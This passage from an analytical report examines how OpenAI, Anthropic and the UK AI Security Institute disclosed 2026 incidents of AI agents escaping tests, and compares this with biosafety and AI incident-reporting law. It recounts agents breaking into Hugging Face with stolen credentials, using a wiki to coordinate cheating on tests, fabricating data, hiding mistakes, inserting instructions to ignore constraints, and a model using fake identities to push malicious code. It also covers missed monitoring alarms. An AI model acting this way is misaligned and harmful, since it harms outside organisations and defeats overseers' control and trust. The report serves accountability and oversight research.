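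Outsiders can trust a negative result more if someone the holder doesn't control also has a copy of the record. Bloom could recover the deleted sequences because a cloud server still had them. Some of the institute's work may also survive in the emails and data of its American collaborators, which is why Chan has called for subpoenas of research exchanges. American investigators sought copies of the institute's own notebooks in 2021 but did not get them, although NIH had paid for some of the research.

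## How AI developers and a government institute disclosed accidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had the agents' logs and Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, so neither company could fully control what the public learned. In Wuhan, by contrast, one government controlled nearly all the records.

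### Six weeks of announcements

The first announcement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company said an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and login credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It had called in outside specialists and law enforcement, but did not know whose AI model was responsible. A company that admits a break-in may lose customers, but Hugging Face was the victim, and it also wanted users to replace their access tokens, which few would do without a reason.

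On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models had carried out the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. It called its findings preliminary and did not say when the attack had happened or which of its controls had failed. In Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, ask for far more information, including a transcript of what the agents did.

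On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. On 5 August its staff told the Black Hat security conference that the events leading to the attack had begun in May, when agents started leaving one another messages on an internal file-sharing system. A 37-page report followed on 26 August.

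The report contained the most damaging facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced that alarm to the agents' message board and let the test continue. The agents had also reached systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. On 19 July, after Hugging Face's notice, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

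OpenAI disclosed the worst findings last, but the five weeks it needed to read the logs of hundreds of agents could explain that order without any intent to hold them back. This explanation is less convincing for the June alarm, because staff dealt with it at the time and the public didn't hear about it until two months later.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face had published its own technical account on 29 July. It was a few pages shorter but contained code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, so readers could check parts of OpenAI's story against it.

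### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI said in its July announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It added that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. Many readers probably took the announcement to mean that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the agents.

The August report gives a less flattering sequence of events. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal tool flagged unusual activity. On 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

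California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI "claims that it only became aware of its loss of control" after Hugging Face informed it days later. The state treats this as proof of alarming gaps in the company's monitoring.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's staff found the decisive evidence themselves, but only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The alert of 19 July might have led them to it anyway, but it came on the day the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, so it may have concerned that break-in instead of the attack on Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face told OpenAI anything directly or OpenAI read the public notice. In any case, OpenAI didn't know whose agents were behind the attack until about a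 week after it ended.

The difference in emphasis fits what each side had to gain. In July, OpenAI had reason to make its monitoring look effective. Once state lawyers were involved, it had more reason to stress that it had not known about the attack, because a company that knowingly let it run would be in much worse trouble. But California can also use OpenAI's ignorance against it.

OpenAI admitted responsibility within about a day of finding the evidence, which is faster than for most biological accidents. But it was likely to be found out anyway, because Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and forensic specialists and law enforcement were already involved. A company acting only out of prudence would also have confessed, so the admission is weak evidence of OpenAI's honesty.

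### The wiki that nobody was watching

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, and for about two months they exchanged ways of cheating on the tests OpenAI had set them.

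The public learned of this from outsiders. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, describes how Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, searched the open web in late August for signs of stray AI agents. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. They found more than 15,000 edits, and with two colleagues they rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Reuters published the story on 4 September.

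Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) repeats its finding that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), some employees, whom Reuters did not name, said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the accusation concerned executives.

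Unnamed employees may have grievances, and outsiders cannot check what anyone told them. But OpenAI confirmed that the incident happened, and it did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited. If officials did know for several weeks, they probably knew before the 26 August report. That report described agents using a message board to plan how to cheat, so it would have been a natural place to mention a second one.

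In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training and testing. Misalignment is the company's word for AI systems failing to follow human values and safety goals. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents of misalignment, "not just misalignment properties of our models".

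This explanation has some merit, because OpenAI had disclosed misbehaviour in general terms. On 20 July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that earlier tests had missed in a model its staff were using internally, and said the company had paused access to that model. Stan's criticism is that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds particular cases. For example, it had told the public that its new Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but the owner of a German wiki cannot learn from such a general warning that somebody's agents have taken over the site.

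The wiki incident was also less serious than breaking into a company, which may be why OpenAI saw no need to announce it. That explanation is less convincing after July, when people were asking about such incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, so it may have come only after the Reuters story. Nolan notes that no American law required disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds that the incident does not fit neatly into the categories of the European code that OpenAI signed.

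The two cases match the theory of disclosure fairly well. Hugging Face had a security team, a record of the attack and a reason to look for the culprit. The wiki had almost no users, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought that nobody would connect the edits with its agents. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face accident within a day of finding the evidence, but published nothing about the wiki accident until outsiders had. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the accidents also differed in seriousness, which would explain some of the contrast. The wiki's edit history was public, and other researchers are now likely to search for similar traces, so a developer that keeps quiet next time is more likely to be found out.

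### OpenAI's rules for reporting on itself

Eleven days after its statement on the wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, go on a slower track, though the company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

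Both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident involved other organisations, so they would probably have gone on the slow track. The public would hear soonest about events that stayed mostly inside OpenAI.

The framework also lets the company delay details for reasons of security, law or responsible disclosure. Responsible disclosure means giving a software maker time to repair a flaw before others hear of it. Some of these delays are necessary, because a notice that explained an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The legal exception is broader for a company under investigation in several states, because its lawyers can nearly always find a risk in publishing.

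OpenAI decides in every case whether to disclose. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose something, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. If Reuters' account of the wiki is right, senior people chose to stay silent. An appeal would help when a cautious middle manager is blocking a report, but would do little when senior leaders are themselves reluctant. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes its voluntary step will inform shared standards and regulation.

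OpenAI published six reports with the framework. All six concern unreleased models or training runs, according to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to summaries it wrote for its own later use, including some to disregard its constraints. In another, a model answering questions about company earnings looked for other people's leaked access keys and used one. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. The other reports concern a model that learned to hide mistakes, models that passed messages between training runs, and two kinds of unapproved upload to public websites.

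According to the framework's opening, OpenAI observed this behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI may not have noticed it right away. Either way, the public learned of it much later than the new deadlines would allow.

Most of the six would count as near misses or minor incidents in a biological laboratory. The violations that American factories disclosed to the Environmental Protection Agency were also mostly small. OpenAI's disclosures are still useful, because other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models. The company had little commercial reason to tell people that its models invent data. It also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

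### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Legal consequences began while OpenAI was still investigating. By late August, the attorneys general of several states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. In the week of the August report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company for evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks by the company's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. The most widely quoted claim is that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

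The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. No court has yet decided the case, and a company may resist a subpoena because it has something to hide or because its lawyers think the demand is too broad.

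If the redacted messages are what they appear to be, OpenAI had told some affected organisations about incidents it had not described publicly. That would be normal practice in computer security, and it helps the people who most need to know, but it does not help anyone else judge how often such incidents happen.

According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every customer who had read a misleading safety claim, and there were a million such customers, the penalties would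 total $5 billion.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It pointed to its technical report, a report it had commissioned from outside researchers, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and the new framework. It said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. It added that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

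### Did candour bring these costs?

A manager at another laboratory might conclude that OpenAI should have said less. The preservation requests and the Alabama subpoena came after its July admission, and before then no state knew which company to ask. California's case also draws on what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI conceded in its August report that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and the state accuses the company of ignoring or missing such signs. The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI.

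But silence would probably not have kept the states from acting for long. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and investigators with its records and subpoena power had a good chance of tracing it to OpenAI. OpenAI would then have faced the same questions about its testing, along with a charge of concealment. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding the full list of incidents. Publishing the full list would have weakened the second accusation, but it would also have given the state more accidents to sue over.

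Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. California's suit names neither company, though both should have been at risk if admitting an accident were enough to prompt a lawsuit. The comparison is rough, because their accidents may have been less serious (OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack its most severe event of this kind) and California may still act against them. On this evidence, investigators stepped in because the attack was severe and the victim exposed it, and they then drew some of their material from OpenAI's disclosures.

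OpenAI's experience with the figure of 80 could still discourage other companies from disclosing accidents. OpenAI gave the figure to an office that was already investigating, and it soon appeared in a public complaint. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reported it as agents having "escaped containment more than 80 times", which sounds worse and may not mean the same thing. Because the investigation had already begun, OpenAI would have earned a small discount on its penalty at most under Kaplow and Shavell's model. But a company that discloses such a count next year before anyone asks has no assurance of better treatment.

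Several explanations fit the timing of Anthropic's and Meta's admissions. After OpenAI's admission, silence from its rivals may have started to look suspicious, as the theory of unravelling predicts. The second and third companies to admit something also attract less attention than the first. Or Anthropic and Meta may have searched their old logs only after hearing what had happened at OpenAI, and reported what they found.

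Admitting an accident can be good publicity for an AI developer, though it rarely is for a laboratory reporting a needle-stick injury. A model that breaks into a well-defended company is evidently powerful. OpenAI's July announcement mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Two weeks later, the British government's AI testers reported an accident of their own. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators then wondered whether the whole thing was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Nothing suggests that anyone staged either accident, and the subpoenas make it less likely that anyone did. But because an AI developer may benefit from admitting an accident, its admission is somewhat weaker evidence of honesty than the same admission from a virology laboratory.

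### A government institute's own accident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It normally reports on other people's models, but its accident happened during one of these tests, so it had to report on itself.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and it found that in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

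AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and listed several of its own mistakes in it. It had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In a number of runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. OpenAI's first announcement included much less about the company's own mistakes.

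AISI's decision to disclose was easier than OpenAI's. The attack had failed, and AISI has no share price or customers. Its purpose is to find dangerous behaviour, so the accident also showed why it should exist, a point made in the report. But a testing body that lets the models it tests attack the public can lose the trust of ministers and of the companies that lend it those models. AISI could perhaps have kept quiet, since the maintainer had seen the malicious code but had no obvious way of knowing who was behind it. Still, the secret would have been hard to keep with so many people informed. Two AI companies had an interest in what their models had done, and AISI had to tell GitHub, the platform where the agent had acted, to get what the agent had left there removed.

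Some of the report's phrasing is still too favourable to AISI. AISI writes that it has strong safety practices and identified the behaviour through its own procedures. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and general network monitoring picked it up three days later, after at least one outsider had already challenged the code in public.

AISI (2026) returned to the accident on 23 October to examine why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

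The August report was mostly about the institute's own arrangements, while the October report was mostly about the model. Both sets of causes are probably real, but AISI looks better if readers remember the model's. Anthropic had the opposite interest, yet it published its own analysis alongside AISI's and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. It could have stressed only the open internet access, the missing filters and the faulty instructions. A company's confirmation of a finding that makes its own product look bad is better evidence than either party's account of its own good practices. Anthropic may have wanted a reputation for candour, but it had little reason to exaggerate the fault.

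### Six reports, 80 losses of control

These disclosures produced several numbers, and it is tempting to compare them.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Published reports, some of which cover repeated behaviour | OpenAI's own choice of cases |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing | California's summary of what OpenAI told it |
| 10 | Test runs with unsanctioned action, out of 122 | AISI's review of one exercise |
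| 19 | Separate actions within those ten runs | The same review |
| More than 15,000 | Edits to one website | Outside researchers' search |

Dividing six by 80 does not show that OpenAI has published less than a tenth of its accidents, because the six reports are not a sample of the 80. One report describes a model that hid mistakes in a training run. That model didn't escape from anything, so the 80 may not include it. The 80 presumably include the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI disclosed that separately. Some reports also cover more than one event. The one about altered summaries covers 27, and one about uploads covers two that happened three months apart.

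Nobody outside the case knows what California's figure counts. "Lost control" could mean that an agent briefly reached the open internet, or that it broke into somebody's database. It is also unclear whether the phrase came from OpenAI or the state. If hundreds of agents attack one company over a weekend, that could count as one loss of control or several hundred.

How large an accident appears depends on the unit used to count it. AISI's report counts the same events as one security incident, ten bad runs and 19 unsanctioned actions, and a newspaper could truthfully report any of the three numbers. The institute says that most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

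Wei and Heim list seven ways in which systems for reporting AI incidents differ. Three of them account for much of the confusion here: the type of incident covered, whether near misses are included, and whether anyone can force a company to report. OpenAI chose its six reports voluntarily, mostly from events that did little damage, but it gave California its count while under investigation. The California count would probably be larger even if the company had been equally honest both times.

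AISI also published the number of runs, which makes its figures the most informative of the set. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates apply only to one exercise with the usual filters off, and Sol's is based on a single bad run, so it could easily be too high or too low. OpenAI gave no total number of tests for its 80 cases. Agents got out of control in one test in a hundred if there were 8,000 tests, but in one in a hundred thousand if there were eight million. The figure also does not show that OpenAI's testing is more dangerous than that of a rival that has published no count.

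Better numbers would require access to records of what the agents did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. With those records, an investigator could apply one definition to every company's incidents and distinguish agents that broke out from those that someone had carelessly let out. California says it asked OpenAI for detailed information about the incidents and did not get it.

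## What the law requires laboratories to report, and to whom

OpenAI gave California its count of more than 80 losses of control only after the state had begun to investigate. No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such events (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). By contrast, a university must tell federal officials immediately if a technician pricks herself with a needle full of plague bacteria. The table compares the main rules.

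| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | An event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | What WHO or the country publishes | None |
| US rules on select agents | Theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a full form in 7 days | CDC or Department of Agriculture | Yearly totals | Fines, loss of registration |
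| NIH guidelines | Significant accidents in genetic research | Immediately or 30 days | NIH | Reports on request | Loss of funding |
| California SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophe, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Department of Financial Services | No individual reports; anonymised summary for state leaders from 2028 | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
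| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Nothing by default | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

### Governments and outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind governments, not laboratories. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual event, and 24 more to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. It must notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it may well spread abroad, and it may well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A single human case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of influenza always requires notification.

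A government need not tell WHO about a technician who pricks herself with plague bacteria, takes antibiotics and stays well. If she develops plague in her lungs and infects a nurse, the event is serious and unusual, and the government must report it. This duty applies whatever the origin of the outbreak. The government must also tell WHO what it knows about the source "where possible", but if it has not investigated its own laboratory, it has no such information to give.

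After the SARS epidemic, governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 to let WHO act on unofficial reports, such as news stories. WHO can ask a government to confirm a report, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials sent information on 3 January. Unofficial reports make an outbreak harder to hide, but an accident that infects nobody rarely leads to such reports.

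A government that breaks these rules faces no sanction. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a "non-punitive" committee to help countries comply. If a government will not cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries, which may then restrict trade or travel. Russia could go more than three weeks without publicly answering WHO's key questions about the death in Irkutsk and face no legal penalty.

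### Dangerous pathogens and the secrecy law of 2002

The American rules on select agents apply much earlier, whether or not anyone falls ill. A registered laboratory must immediately tell CDC or the Department of Agriculture about any theft, loss or release of an agent, and a release includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory.

Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, the basis of the present rules, in 2002, a few months after letters containing anthrax had killed five people. The act tightened control over dangerous germs and toxins and exempted much of the resulting paperwork from freedom-of-information requests. In response to such requests, the agencies may not disclose a laboratory's notification of a theft, loss or release, registration documents, details of a laboratory's security, or compilations that show which laboratory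 holds what. Congress receives yearly figures. If a release outside containment threatens public health, officials must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public.

The security argument for this secrecy is that an accident report could help someone steal plague bacteria, for example by naming the institution that keeps them, the strain and a door that did not lock. Someone could also piece together sensitive information from several reports that look harmless separately. Secrecy may also encourage laboratories to report accidents, since confidentiality has encouraged reporting in aviation.

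But scientists routinely publish papers that name both their institution and the germ they study, so anyone with access to a library can already compile much of the list. Secrecy also does little against insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory, who would not have needed a list. However, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The exemption also covers the whole notification, including details that would not help a thief, such as how a glove tore.

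The public, including people who live near a laboratory, can learn that there were 219 releases in 2019, but not whether they were spread over a hundred laboratories or whether one careless laboratory had fifty of them. Officials could publish old reports with the institution and strain removed, which would address most of the security concern.

The same accident can fall under two rules with different degrees of secrecy. If the plague strain is genetically modified, the university reports the needle-stick to both NIH and CDC. The Intercept obtained 18 years of reports to NIH by requesting them, but the 2002 law keeps the report to CDC secret.

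Many countries have no such rules. Their governments have promised to tell WHO about dangerous events, but the ministry may not learn of them if no national law requires laboratories to report them. Britain's 2013 workplace-safety regulations are unusually broad. They require employers to report any incident that released, or could have released, a biological agent likely to cause severe illness.

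### Three state laws with the same trigger

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier AI developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier developers as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law lists require actual harm.

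New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that some Illinois provisions start later. Only California's law was therefore in force during the 2026 accidents.

The deadlines differ more than the triggers. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours, which can begin earlier, once a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The developer therefore cannot wait until it has finished investigating to report. Illinois also allows 72 hours from that point and requires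 developers to report to both a state agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

A California report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public cannot request it under the state's public records law. To justify this, legislators argued, much as Congress had in 2002, that reports might contain information that could threaten public safety. The state will instead publish anonymised totals.

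Both states had considered broader reporting requirements. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and in 2025 New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act. Both bills would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had asked for, if the event showed an increased risk of very serious harm. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

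### Did the state laws cover the Hugging Face break-in?

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and a person is hurt or killed | No: nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | No: the damage was far too small |
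| The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The break-in did not meet the second test only because it was too small. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

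Whether the fourth category applies is disputed, and several conditions must all hold for it to apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But an agent that uses every available means to solve a task is not necessarily hiding anything, and it was unclear from OpenAI's first announcement whether these agents had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's later report described a message board on which agents planned how to cheat. That makes deception more plausible, though agents can coordinate without concealing it from their developer.

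The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well the models could hack in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that this attack was far from a catastrophe, since it caused little financial damage and no injuries. A model that escapes and hacks a company without help has shown an ability that could one day do enormous damage, but they respond that most improvements in AI increase what a model could do. They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report.

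California's officials also said that the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, now says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no AI breakout that had clearly met the threshold. The state's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, could truthfully record no critical safety incidents in a year when OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times.

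A wider law would not have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face incident any sooner. Its staff found the decisive evidence on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July, before California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. A wider law might have made more difference in the case of the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, because the company said nothing about it until outsiders found it.

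### Did European law cover it?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

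The Act doesn't specify how many days developers have to report an incident, but the code of practice that OpenAI signed does. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. According to The Next Web, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report other serious harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether the break-in counts as a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that OpenAI had to report it, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes it, since the attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not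 binding. The code of practice is also voluntary, though a company that has signed it cannot easily argue that a serious breach does not concern the AI Office.

Whether the Act applies to models under test is also disputed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a developer's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Lawyers say this exemption means the Act does not cover testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

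The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An escape does not fit that phrase well, since OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale. If it was on the European market, OpenAI can hardly argue that everything it did with that model came before release. That argument would be stronger for an accident involving only unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

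OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway. It did not formally report another event, in May 2026, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers revealed this in September and said that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may interpret the duty to report rather narrowly. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but according to other coverage, the Commission received a report at an unknown date.

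The AI Office has more power to follow up than California's emergency office. Since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack ended, it has been able to demand information, fine companies, and restrict or recall their models. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. The office can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if the company had no duty to report the incident.

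The Commission's reporting form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but regulators can still investigate the facts in the report.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's reporting rule requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

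### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after admitting the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

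On a charitable reading, OpenAI had learned from its accident. Its definition does not require anyone to be hurt, and the word "could" extends it to near misses. A law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so a company that watched its models carefully would no longer be at a disadvantage to one that did not. OpenAI had already adopted some of these safeguards, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

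That cost is also the main reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, cites an expert who thinks the request may help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford. The request could also make the company look responsible to regulators and investors while several states were asking it to preserve evidence.

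The proposal's wording partly supports the sceptics. Anyone can edit DseWiki, so the agents that filled it with messages had no security controls to bypass and no confidential information to take. OpenAI's definition would probably not have covered what they did. If Reuters is right about when officials learned of the wiki, those officials may already have known about it when OpenAI published its proposal. OpenAI may still have been sincere, since a company can want a stricter law and also prefer a definition that excludes incidents that embarrass it.

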